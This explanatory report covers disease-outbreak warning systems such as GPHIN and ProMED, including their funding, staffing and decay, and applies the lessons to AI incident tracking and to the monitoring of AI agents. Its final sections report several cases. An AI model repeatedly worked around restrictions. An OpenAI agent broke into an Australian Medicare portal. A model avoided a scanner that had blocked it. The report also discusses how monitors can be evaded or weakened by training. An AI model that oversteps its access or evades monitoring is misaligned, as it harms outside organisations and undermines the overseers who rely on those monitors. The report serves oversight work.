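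Even a real improvement might not be due to AI. During the same period, countries may have built laboratories, trained staff and improved reporting from clinics. Recording who first noticed each outbreak would be one way to separate the effects. If nurses and local officials reported 45 of 50 outbreaks before any article about them appeared, media scanning could explain the improvement in at most five.

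### The 24-hour target

Whether WHO can meet its 2030 goal of detecting and understanding new threats within 24 hours of their appearance depends heavily on what "appearance" means. If it means the first patient's illness, the goal is impossible for many diseases. The Wuhan patient admitted on 18 December 2019 had symptoms common in winter, and his doctors had no reason to suspect a new virus until the usual treatment failed. Even after they suspected one, sequencing took several days.

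If "appearance" means the first public report, the world came close to the goal for detection in 2019. HealthMap and ProMED both sent alerts within about a day of the notice appearing online. But no one outside China understood how dangerous the virus was, and the outbreak still became a pandemic.

A more useful definition would start the clock when a health worker first suspects something unusual. That is early enough to matter, but still gives a country a chance of responding within a day. It would also count the days Wuhan's doctors and officials went without telling the public, which a clock starting at the first news report would omit.

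WHO could make the target checkable by publishing five dates for every serious outbreak: the first known illness, the first suspicion, the first report outside the affected area, verification, and the first action to control it. The record would need to include outbreaks that countries found very late, and investigators would sometimes have to correct the early dates when they discovered older cases. A country that met the target in 90 per cent of outbreaks but took a month in each of the other 10 per cent would then have to explain the delays.

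## Keeping a warning system funded, staffed and maintained

WHO's 2030 target will mean little if the warning systems are in poor condition by then, and most deteriorate between emergencies. When a system works well, outbreaks stay small and few people hear about them, so a successful year looks much like a year without outbreaks. The system still needs funding every year, and the managers who decide what to cut have usually left their jobs before anyone needs what they cut.

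If a severe pandemic has a one-in-30 chance of starting in any given year, a manager who stays in the job for three years has about a 10 per cent chance of facing one. About nine in ten such managers could therefore cut a post, save the salary and leave without seeing any harm from it.

### GPHIN's budget and staff

GPHIN cost about 2.1 million to 4.1 million Canadian dollars a year from 2009 to 2021. Its parent agency had never given it a separate account, so finance staff had to go through old spending records by hand to produce these figures for the Public Health Agency of Canada review panel.

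| Financial year | Full-time positions | Salaries (million dollars) | Total spending (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 16.4 | 1.30 | 3.08 |
| 2012–13 | 14.4 | 1.42 | 2.90 |
| 2014–15 | 14.7 | 1.39 | 2.12 |
| 2015–16 | 12.8 | 1.11 | 4.06 |
| 2017–18 | 11.5 | 1.09 | 3.11 |
| 2019–20 | 10.9 | 1.07 | 2.80 |
| 2020–21 | 12.2 | 1.17 | 2.72 |

The low total for 2014–15 excludes news feeds and hosting, which typically cost $600,000 to $800,000 a year. Costs peaked the following year, partly because of the move to new servers.

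Between 2010–11 and 2019–20, the number of staff fell by a third but total spending fell by only 9 per cent, so anyone tracking only spending would have seen little wrong. A government-wide deficit-reduction programme cut two staff in 2012–13, and the agency attributes the later changes to operational demands and staff leave. It added temporary posts for Ebola in 2014 and 2016, so it could fund extra help once an emergency had started.

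The remaining GPHIN team relied heavily on a few people. Two analysts had been there since before the system's 2004 relaunch, and if both had retired in the same year, GPHIN would have lost much of its knowledge of how to search its main news database. Most analysts' official job grades had not changed for more than a decade.

GPHIN also lost its technical adviser in 2017 and still had no replacement when the panel reported four years later. The adviser had fixed day-to-day problems and explained the analysts' needs to the engineers. Afterwards the analysts, who were not technical experts, had to do both jobs themselves and also help foreign users whose access had failed. The loss was easy to overlook because the Daily Report still went out every morning.

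Oversight was weakening at the same time. The agency's post of Chief Health Surveillance Officer had been empty since 2017, and nobody had reassigned its main duties. The last review of all 82 of the agency's surveillance systems was in 2016.

### How a contractor came to own GPHIN's software

In December 2002, Health Canada signed a research agreement with Alis Technologies, a Canadian machine-translation company. Alis contributed about a million dollars' worth of work and in return could sell the platform for uses outside public health. Alis filed for bankruptcy in 2003. The agreement passed to NStein Technologies, another Canadian company, which already knew the system and received similar rights in 2004.

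This arrangement gave GPHIN machine translation that the government could not have built itself, and NStein kept the project going through the bankruptcy. But GPHIN's funding did not cover maintenance or further development, and government computers did not meet the system's security requirements, so a private company hosted it.

The agreement with NStein expired in March 2009. The agency's computing department was supposed to take over the next day to save money, but it lacked the staff and equipment, so NStein stayed on under contract. In 2010 a larger company, Open Text, bought NStein. By then, according to the panel, the two companies owned the whole system, including the intellectual property. The panel does not explain how a licence to sell the software in other fields became ownership of all of it.

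From then on, the agency had to go through the contractor for every change, which was slow and expensive. This is a serious handicap for a detector that needs frequent adjustment. If a new disease needs a new category, or a filter starts discarding the wrong articles, the people who notice the problem need to be able to fix it that week.

The government took the system back through a renewal project with the National Research Council, its own research organisation. The first phase began in January 2016 and was urgent because the annual hosting fee was due in June and the Rio Olympics were approaching. The council delivered a replacement on schedule. The second phase, which added new features, went less smoothly. A 2018 review found that managers had run it the same way as the much simpler first phase, and the agreement between the two government bodies gave the health agency little power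 to refuse delivery or withhold payment.

The whole project cost 7.9 million dollars, nearly three times GPHIN's average annual spending. Only part of that went toward regaining control, since some paid for new features, but a clause in the original contract keeping the code and all improvements publicly owned would have been far cheaper.

### Fixes that nobody installed

Owning the software did not ensure that anybody maintained it. The National Research Council told the panel that it had kept working on the new platform after its October 2018 launch and had made hundreds of fixes and improvements. These were all on its development server, and by the time the panel reported in May 2021, the agency had not moved any of them to the version that analysts used.

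Analysts said the system was slow and sometimes crashed. The same search could give different results, and the function for saving or publishing an article often froze. The live version was so far behind that the panel found it hard to tell how good the software really was.

The agency said it had put off all changes to GPHIN until a planned move to new servers. It scheduled the move for March 2020, but this would have taken GPHIN offline for about five working days just as COVID-19 was spreading, so postponing it was reasonable. But the agency had already gone about 17 months without installing anything, and the panel did not accept that the pandemic explained the whole delay.

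As a rough estimate, six analysts who each lost 15 minutes a weekday to freezes and crashes would have lost about 940 hours over the two-and-a-half-year delay, or 25 working weeks for one person. GPHIN would also miss news if it went offline for five days. Other systems could cover that gap if it were announced in advance, but nobody covers for analysts while they wait for a page to load.

The panel recommended installing the fixes quickly and making the next version modular, so that engineers could replace one part, such as translation, without rebuilding the rest. GPHIN's last technical adviser had argued for the same design before leaving. The agency promised to finish the move by March 2022 and set aside 400,000 dollars for it, but its later evaluation found that a project to replace the platform was behind schedule.

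### ProMED's crisis in 2023

ProMED declined much more publicly. On 14 July 2023, its parent body, the International Society for Infectious Diseases (ISID), told users in a letter, *Important Updates to ProMED* (2023), that the service was "in dire financial straits". An appeal for a million dollars, launched in October 2022, had raised $20,000, about a dollar for each of ProMED's 20,000 subscribers.

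The letter blamed ProMED's traditional funders, which had switched to paying for projects because they assumed that governments and international bodies would cover running costs. According to ISID, several government and business users were also redistributing ProMED's data in breach of its terms and would not or could not help pay for it. Everybody benefited whether or not they contributed, so each could leave the cost to others. ProMED received almost none of the money that COVID-19 brought into disease surveillance, even though it had just given one of the most famous warnings in the history of public health.

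ISID responded by limiting ProMED searches to the previous month's posts and announcing that it would start charging. It had already switched off ProMED's Twitter and RSS feeds (automatic lists of new posts) on 2 June to stop other organisations copying them.

On 3 August, 21 of ProMED's 38 paid editors and moderators went on strike, according to Science's *Long-running ProMED email service for alerting world to disease outbreaks* (2023). In a letter, they complained of a lack of attention and support from ISID and suggested that ProMED find a new home. Three more people soon signed it. ProMED had been issuing eight to ten alerts a day before its output slowed to a trickle.

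MacKinnon, ISID's chief executive, replied the next day. She apologised for poor communication and confirmed that some moderators' pay would be up to two months late, but wrote that ProMED had "always operated on a shoestring budget". More than a year of talks with its heaviest users had produced no money, and nobody had formally offered a partnership. She saw subscriptions as the only option.

Both sides had a case. The moderators were doing skilled work for an organisation that paid them late and planned to end free access to a service they had helped build. ISID had covered ProMED's costs since 1999 and could not keep doing so without more funding. The crisis also shows how fragile a moderated system can be, since ProMED's warnings nearly stopped on a day when its servers were working normally.

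### ProMED in 2026

ProMED survived, but most of its content is no longer free. Maxwell (2023), ProMED's director of disease surveillance, told users in October 2023 that paid tiers would begin in early 2024. They began in April 2025, when ProMED's *Coming Soon* says every user had to choose a subscription tier on a new website. After a short introductory period, ProMED (2025) told users that the free tier gives access to five full posts a month. In November 2024, ProMED had also formed what its news page calls a long-term strategic alliance with samdesk, a commercial crisis-monitoring company.

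In *31 Years Strong and Still Growing* (August 2025), ISID acknowledged that many users were upset. It said the aim was a funding model that did not rely entirely on donors, and that the work was unfinished.

ISID's *2025 Impact Report* gives 14,962 users and 8,447 posts for the year. If "users" means the same as the 20,000 subscribers of 2023, ProMED has lost about a quarter of its readers. The number of posts, about 23 a day, isn't a good measure of outbreak reporting because some posts summarise research. On 5 October 2026, ProMED's home page, *Protecting Global Health, One Alert at a Time*, listed 21 posts from that day. Eight summarised research, mostly on antimicrobial resistance, and the other 13 reported cases of disease, including cholera in a Congolese prison and botulism from fish in Kazakhstan.

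ProMED's moderators still do the work that is hardest to automate. On 4 October ProMED posted a report that a laboratory worker had died of pneumonic plague in Irkutsk, Russia. A Russian-language post the next day carried a denial that the death was from plague. Two days earlier, moderators had asked readers for information about an unexplained fish die-off in Viet Nam.

Under the paywall, a free user can open fewer than 1 per cent of ProMED's posts, although everyone can see the titles. If these rules had applied in December 2019, a doctor who had used up the month's allowance would have seen a title about undiagnosed pneumonia but not the moderator's comparison with SARS. ProMED also depends on tips from doctors, and those who can no longer read it may stop sending them. ISID could check this by publishing how many posts began with a reader's tip, by country, before and after April 2025.

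### HealthMap, BlueDot and EIOS

HealthMap is still running. *Six AI Frontiers as Global Public Good* listed it as a free public service in June 2026, and it now also supplies BEACON, the outbreak-reporting service it helped launch.

The same list describes BlueDot as a paid service for organisations. Canada's health agency has run several pilot projects with BlueDot and set up a central office to distribute its licences, so a government with its own warning system found the service useful enough to buy. But a private company does not have to disclose how many analysts it employs, how often its software fails or how much money it has left. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether BlueDot is in better or worse condition than GPHIN was in 2021.

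WHO has had to cut its budget since the United States, long its largest funder, announced in January 2025 that it would leave. EIOS still kept growing that year, but the number of countries with access is a poor measure of how many analysts those countries can still afford.

### Cuts to the services behind the reports

Budget cuts elsewhere could do more damage than cuts to the monitoring systems. *Quick takes*, from the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, reports an analysis estimating that health and development programmes in 29 countries could lose more than $4 billion from the US government and the Global Fund by 2029. That averages about $140 million per country.

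The estimate is a projection and covers far more than surveillance. But a news-scanning system costs little because other people do the expensive work. A nurse has to notice a cluster of cases, a laboratory has to test the samples, and a local official has to answer when WHO asks whether a report is true. If a clinic closes, the software will collect fewer reports from that district, even if more people there are ill.

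*Disease surveillance when systems fail*, a guide from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, describes substitutes for weakened US federal surveillance and concludes that none is as comprehensive as the federal systems were. One of the stronger substitutes, Epic Cosmos, uses patient records from hospitals that run Epic's software. Nearly 40 per cent of US inpatient hospitals use that software, so the data are plentiful. They also arrive quickly, but they cover only the hospitals that take part.

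GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has urged the health department to work with other agencies to improve detection of emerging diseases, according to CIDRAP's *GAO to HHS*. Federal health agencies say they need much more money to prepare for emergencies, as CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports. Agencies usually want more money, so the auditors' advice is stronger evidence of a gap.

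### When one system depends on another

Several of these systems get their information from one another.

| System | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| EIOS | GPHIN, for a fifth of its input in 2021 |
| GPHIN | Factiva, for 84 per cent of its input in 2021 |
| HealthMap | ProMED, among other sources |
| BEACON | HealthMap, and experts who used to work for ProMED |

BEACON shows how hard it is to judge whether a new system adds protection. Slides by Lassmann (2023) present it as a free public good without commercial constraints and describe many of its experts as "ex-ProMED". BEACON gives those people a valuable place to continue their work. But it draws on the same small group of specialists as ProMED, and on HealthMap's web-scanning, so it is less independent than its separate name and website suggest. *BU Launches an Open-Source Infectious Diseases Monitoring Tool*, from Boston University,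 reports that the US National Science Foundation supported the research behind BEACON, but research grants are temporary and the system needs funding every year.

A closure can also go unnoticed. When ISID switched off ProMED's RSS feed, any software that relied on it would have stopped finding new posts. If GPHIN's feed failed, EIOS users would still see about 80 per cent of their usual articles and might assume it was a quiet day. The Robert Koch Institute's evaluation found many such gaps in its own list of sources.

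A system that loses a fifth of its input may miss less than a fifth of outbreaks, because other sources may carry the same news. The operator can estimate the loss from past records. Suppose that EIOS users identified 200 events in six months and that 40 of them first arrived through GPHIN. If 34 of those 40 also arrived by another route within a day, losing GPHIN would have delayed or hidden the other six, or 3 per cent of all events. If all six came from Farsi newspapers, the operator would know to look for a replacement that covers those newspapers.

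Operators could switch off one supplier's feed for most analysts for a day, without telling them, while a small team continues to watch it. This would show how long the others take to notice.

### Public, charitable or commercial ownership

| | Government or WHO (GPHIN, EIOS) | Charity, hospital or university (ProMED, HealthMap, BEACON) | Company (BlueDot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Steady funding, but slow decay is easy to miss | Depends on grants, donations or subscriptions | Lasts as long as clients pay, and the owner can sell it |
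| Openness of alerts | Free, but only to approved users | HealthMap and BEACON are free to all; ProMED now charges for most posts | Clients only |
| Ability to audit | Official auditors can obtain internal records | Anyone can check public posts, but not internal decisions | Outsiders have no right to see records |

The main argument for private ownership is technological. The Canadian panel accepted that companies were using "vastly more powerful tools" and that government had a poor record of adopting new ones. GPHIN's uninstalled fixes are evidence of that poor record. The panel still concluded that Canada should not outsource GPHIN entirely, because surveillance is a basic duty of government. It recommended that the government work with companies and universities but keep the key intellectual property and the ability to change the system quickly.

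GPHIN's history makes this position sensible. Within eight years, one of its contractors went bankrupt and another changed owners. The government also repeatedly failed to maintain the system, but the public found out because auditors and a review panel could read internal e-mails, budgets and contracts. Among other things, they learned that managers had made Alerts harder to approve. If a private company had stopped sending warnings in the same way, its clients might have noticed, but nobody else would have had a right to know why.

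Public money should cover the running costs of warning systems that many countries rely on, and the alerts should be open to everyone. The operator does not have to be a government department. If 20 governments had each paid ProMED $50,000 a year, they would have supplied the $1 million that its appeal failed to raise. In return, they could have asked for free access for everyone, an annual audit and six months' notice of any closure. Companies could still sell extra services, such as forecasts for a particular client, or supply parts that the operator can replace.

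### Checks that reveal decay early

Most of the signs of GPHIN's decline were easy to count years before the panel reported. The limits in the last column below are suggestions for a small team, and a larger team might set stricter ones.

| Check | What it would have shown | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Time that an essential post has been empty | GPHIN's technical adviser: about four years by 2021 | After three months |
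| Age of the oldest fix not yet installed | GPHIN: up to two and a half years | After one month, or within days for a security flaw |
| Time since the last outside evaluation | All of the agency's surveillance systems: five years | After two years |
| Hours a week with no analyst on duty | GPHIN: 68 of 168 | When the number rises, or when nobody is on call |
| Share of sources that have gone silent | Robert Koch Institute: 21 of 56 | When any important source is silent for a week |
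| Months of running costs in the bank | ProMED: too few to pay moderators on time | Below six months |

An outside evaluation has to do more than survey the staff, because people who have worked around a fault for years may no longer think to report it. The panel found that earlier attempts to evaluate the agency's surveillance systems appeared to have relied mainly on self-assessment.

The figures should go every three months to somebody who can approve spending and to the organisations that depend on the system. WHO, for example, had good reason to want this information, because the supplier of a fifth of EIOS's articles had no technical adviser and was running software from 2018. A new manager should receive the past five years' figures on the first day, because a team of 11 may look normal to somebody who does not know it used to have 16.

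## Applying the lessons to warnings about AI systems

Two kinds of work on AI resemble outbreak surveillance. Researchers track the harm that AI does across society, mostly from news reports, much as HealthMap tracks disease. Inside AI companies, software monitors AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) and raises alarms for people to review. The researchers' data is poor. The companies have excellent data but also a commercial reason not to disclose it.

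### What a rising count of AI incidents means

Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of AI incidents rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. These figures come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of media reports.

Such a count combines three quantities:

- Recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that somebody reports.

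The number of reports doubles if twice as many people use chatbots, even when each conversation is as safe as before. It also doubles if journalists become twice as interested. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which uses a language model to classify the database's reports, warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample.

Researchers also disagree about what to count. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), some definitions include harm that could have happened but did not, and it is unclear whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. If a faulty update leads a chatbot to give 500 people the same dangerous advice, the year's total could rise by 1 or by 500, depending on the counting rule.

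### Six phases borrowed from epidemics

During COVID-19, health agencies had to make decisions with unreliable case counts, so they judged which phase the epidemic was in. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging the phase of each type of AI harm in the same way.

| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody was looking |
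| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and very infrequent for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe effects |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work |

A harm in either of the first two phases might need only routine monitoring. A harm that is expanding rapidly, or holding at a high rate that nobody has reduced, would justify an immediate investigation.

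Abraham and colleagues tested whether software could assign these phases from news reports alone. They chose self-driving cars because there is a better source to compare the news reports with. Companies that test autonomous vehicles on California's public roads must report every collision to the state within ten days and their total mileage every year. The researchers applied the same rules, based on the number of incidents and its recent trend, to the AI Incident Database and to the state's collision reports.

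The two sources gave the same phase in only 15.3 per cent of months. Chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7 per cent, given how often each phase appeared in each source. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement:

- Kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

A result this close to zero means that the phases from the news database were almost worthless as a guide to the phases from the mandatory reports. Some of the disagreement was unavoidable, though. In 46 of the 85 months, the database contained no incidents, so the software chose "no evidenced occurrence". California received at least one collision report every month, so those 46 months could never match. In the other 39, the phases matched 13 times, or a third of the time, when chance would give roughly a fifth. That is a little better, but still far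 too weak for a government to act on. (The paper counts 85 months, but the dates it gives span only 74.)

The database was also slow. On average, a report about a self-driving incident appeared 170 days after the incident itself.

### What expert reading recovered

Abraham and colleagues then read the news reports as a self-driving expert might. They left out crashes of Tesla cars, because a human driver was supervising, and concentrated on California. Three reports stood out: Waymo's earliest incident, in February 2016; one involving its competitor Cruise, in June 2022; and an accident in October 2023, after which Cruise left the market.

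The last two roughly match shifts in the state's collision data, presumably those of December 2021 and August 2023. If so, reading the news revealed the first shift about six months late and the second about two months late.

This is weak evidence for relying on experts. The researchers interpreted the database themselves instead of convening a panel, and they presumably knew what the mandatory collision reports showed. They also acknowledge that they found changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. A fairer test would be to give the database to several experts who had never seen the collision reports, ask them to date the changes, and compare their dates with the state's.

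Mileage data greatly changes how we interpret the incident counts. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents was flat while the number per million miles fell. The fall could easily be due to chance, but it would have gone unnoticed without the mileage data.

### Deepfakes, where nobody has to report

Deepfakes are realistic AI-made images, video or audio, often of real people. No law requires anyone to count them, and there is no measure of their use equivalent to mileage. Abraham and colleagues estimated use from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used Google search data to correct for media attention. They found the adjusted risk rose sharply in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, but the raw number of incidents did not surge until 2023.

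The result held when the researchers changed several of the model's settings. But every version used GitHub popularity to measure exposure, and somebody who makes deepfakes with a phone app adds nothing to that measure.

The six-phase rules classified the period since March 2022 as "endemic, mitigated". The researchers used their own judgement to change this to "endemic, unmitigated", because nobody had shown that any outside measure had reduced deepfake risk at a structural level. They may well be right, but a minister would respond very differently to the two labels. Anyone who declares a phase should therefore publish both the software's classification and the reason for any change to it.

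A label can also gain authority as it spreads. In 2026 the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, a headline in The Guardian attributed a similar finding to a "study". Canadian officials worried about a similar effect with GPHIN's Alerts.

Even a correct warning is useful only if someone who receives it can act on it. Uber immediately suspended its autonomous driving after a fatal accident involving one of its cars in 2018, but nobody can recall deepfake software that anonymous users have copied thousands of times. Measured risk fell after TikTok introduced a new policy in August 2020, however, so the platforms that spread deepfakes may be better placed than governments to act on a warning.

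### A count that rises while the rate falls

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimate use and harm separately. They first specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count, and over what period, and then compare two periods.

| | Use is rising | Use is falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use is rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
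| **Harm per use is falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence is too weak to show either trend, they call the harm "unclassifiable".

The main example concerns conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
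|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

Chatbots therefore gave more harmful responses in 2025, but each conversation was less likely to contain one. Someone who looked only at the database would see a sixfold increase and might conclude chatbots had become much more dangerous. A regulator should care about both results, since 1.6 million more harmful conversations is a serious problem even if the safeguards are improving.

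The estimates depend heavily on figures from OpenAI, which reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also reported how often its models responded well. Mengesha and colleagues applied these figures to all chatbots and assumed that the share of harmful responses stayed at 60 per cent until July 2025, so the whole improvement comes from OpenAI's scores for its own models in the last five months of the year.

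A rough check suggests that the direction of the result is fairly robust. If ChatGPT had 60 per cent of the conversations in 2025 and improved as the researchers estimated, while its competitors did not improve, the overall share of harmful responses would still have fallen from 60 to about 44 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues' own model gives probabilities of 59 per cent that the harm was "mitigating", 32 per cent that it was unclassifiable, and 10 per cent that it was escalating.

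The method cannot discover a new type of harm, because somebody has to write the question first. Like indicator-based surveillance, it needs an event-based system alongside it. It also works poorly when attackers hide what they do. Mengesha and colleagues found deepfake scams unclassifiable, although Abraham and colleagues had confidently called deepfake incidents endemic. The two papers address different questions and share three authors, so this isn't a direct contradiction. But the cautious answer looks better supported, since nobody knows how many people the scammers target.

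Current laws will fill few of these gaps. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents only for certain kinds of AI, and doesn't require authorities to combine or publish the reports. California's law and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 cover only a few developers and the most serious events. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports. Abraham and colleagues suggest reporting deadlines that range from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Deadlines would help, but authorities would also need usage figures, which AI companies already have.

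### How AI companies monitor their own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a language model reviewed each session after it ended, including the agent's actions and written reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people. *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (LLMBase, 2026) adds that reviews took place within 30 minutes and that two teams examined the alarms. It also mentions about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, a number that is hard to interpret without knowing how many sessions were reviewed and what share of the alerts proved correct.

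OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a detection system that had four automated layers by October. First, activation probes check the model's internal activity for warning signs. A second model then acts as a reviewer, an AI agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows before people respond. India's Health Sentinel narrows down news articles in much the same way.

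An incident earlier in the year shows why monitors need to review whole sessions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for very long tasks had repeatedly worked around restrictions during internal use. Each step could look acceptable by itself even though the full sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the entire task. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm.

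This gives the final decision to the person whose work has stopped. A user with a deadline has a strong incentive to treat the alarm as false, just as a Canadian vice-president had an incentive not to sign an Alert. Somebody else should approve the restart after a severe alarm, and the company should check a sample of the sessions that users resumed themselves.

The published evidence on reliability is limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. This was a sensible first test, but like the bird-flu archive searches, it probably overstates performance in daily use. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found gaps in monitoring coverage as of July. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*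 (2026) treats monitoring as one of three kinds of evidence about a model's behaviour, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, and describes the limits of each.

Reading what a model writes may also become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder for people and software to monitor than that of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic is developing tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly, and already uses some in its monitors, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

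### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal held no patient records, but the agent read files that were not public. The dates below come mainly from documents tabled in the Australian parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

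| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the e-mail during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
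| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI sent the e-mail to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and described a "security vulnerability". The message explained that an OpenAI model had used the vulnerability to read files, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it arrived in a queue that staff checked once a day. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Australia's cyber security centre heard about it on 15 September. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it notified them unacceptable.

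OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it, and the news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Better detection would have shortened only the first of these three delays. Canada's longest delay over COVID-19, like the last two here, came after detection.

The International Health Regulations give states 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to notify WHO. If OpenAI had followed that timetable from 12 August, it would have told Australia by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. WHO also deals with a designated office in each country, so an urgent message should not end up in a general mailbox.

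The comparison is not entirely fair to OpenAI. A breach of a statistics portal is far less serious than an international health emergency, OpenAI volunteered the information, and Australia had no AI-specific reporting law. The 72-hour timetable also would not have affected the first 54 days, because the 72 hours start only when somebody knows about the event. A company could always meet such a deadline by never looking for incidents. Any reporting duty should therefore come with a duty to monitor, and companies should publish both the time from each incident to its discovery and the time from discovery to notification.

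### A review system in numbers

The following design uses invented figures. Suppose a company's agents complete 200,000 sessions a day, and 20 of these include a serious unauthorised action, such as entering another organisation's computer system.

A first filter with 95 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity checks every session. An AI investigator then examines the full logs of the sessions that the filter flags. It recognises 90 per cent of the real cases that reach it and rejects 95 per cent of the others.

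| Stage | Sessions received | Real cases received | Sessions passed on | Real cases passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 200,000 | 20 | 2,019 | 19 |
| AI investigator | 2,019 | 19 | 117 | 17 |
| Human reviewers | 117 | 17 | | |

Fewer than 1 per cent of the first filter's alarms are correct, because real cases are rare. Reviewers would see the alarms that pass the second stage, of which about 15 per cent are correct. That should be enough to keep reviewers attentive.

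**Reviewers.** If each alarm takes 15 minutes to review, 117 alarms a day take about 29 hours. Two reviewers on each of three daily shifts, with six productive hours each, could supply 36 hours. Covering a full year takes 2,190 individual shifts, which requires about ten people if each works 220 shifts. Unlike GPHIN, the company would have somebody on duty at all times.

The software should pause all 117 sessions as soon as the investigator flags them, before a person reviews them. About 100 of these pauses would be mistakes, but they would affect only one session in 2,000. Pausing at the first filter would interrupt about one session in 100. That might still be worthwhile for agents that can reach other organisations' systems.

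**Approver and deadlines.** Reviewers should examine the most severe alarms within 30 minutes and the rest within four hours. When a confirmed case affects another organisation, the shift leader should decide within two hours whether to warn it. If the leader does not decide in time, the warning should go out automatically. It should reach a named security contact within 24 hours of confirmation, and the shift leader should telephone if nobody acknowledges it within four hours of sending. Executives should receive the warning at the same time as the affected organisation, but should not be able to block it. If one confirmed case a week affects another organisation, the shift leader would make only about 50 such decisions a year, leaving time to write down the reasons for each.

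**Discarded sessions.** The company also needs to know which real cases its filters miss. Reading a random sample worked well in the invented GPHIN example but would not work here, because the first filter rejects about 198,000 sessions a day and only one of them is a real case. Somebody who read 100 rejected sessions every day for a year would probably find no real cases, and that result would not rule out the filter missing as many as 16 a day.

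The second stage is easier to check. It rejects about 1,900 sessions a day, of which two are real cases. Reviewers could use five of their spare hours each day to read 20 of the rejected sessions, and would find a missed case about every 50 days. To check the first filter, the company would have to rely mainly on planted test cases. If testers plant 60 in a month and the filter catches 51, its sensitivity is probably between 74 and 92 per cent. Whenever reviewers confirm a new type of misbehaviour, the company should also search all its old logs for it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through such a retrospective review.

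### Where AI differs from disease

Governments may conceal an outbreak from a news-monitoring system such as GPHIN, but the virus itself does not change its behaviour in response to monitoring, whereas an AI system might. In the July case, OpenAI's model wrote openly that it was avoiding a scanner that had blocked it. A more capable model might do the same without writing anything down.

Training can also make a monitor look better than it is, even if the model isn't deliberately hiding its misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times in a month. A monitor catches 95 per cent of the 80 obvious cases and 20 per cent of the 20 subtle ones, so it raises 80 correct alarms. The company then trains the model to avoid whatever the monitor caught, which eliminates 90 per cent of the obvious cases but none of the subtle ones. The next month, there are 28 cases and about 12 correct alarms.

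| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 100 | 28 | Down 72% |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 12 | Down 85% |
| Monitor's sensitivity | 80% | 41% | Down by half |

The model has improved less than the fall in alarms suggests, and the monitor now misses most of the remaining misbehavior. If the training taught the model to misbehave more subtly instead of less often, alarms could fall without any improvement. Keeping at least one monitor whose results nobody uses for training would be safer. This monitor should work differently from the others, because several monitors built on the same model could share blind spots, as the outbreak systems probably did.

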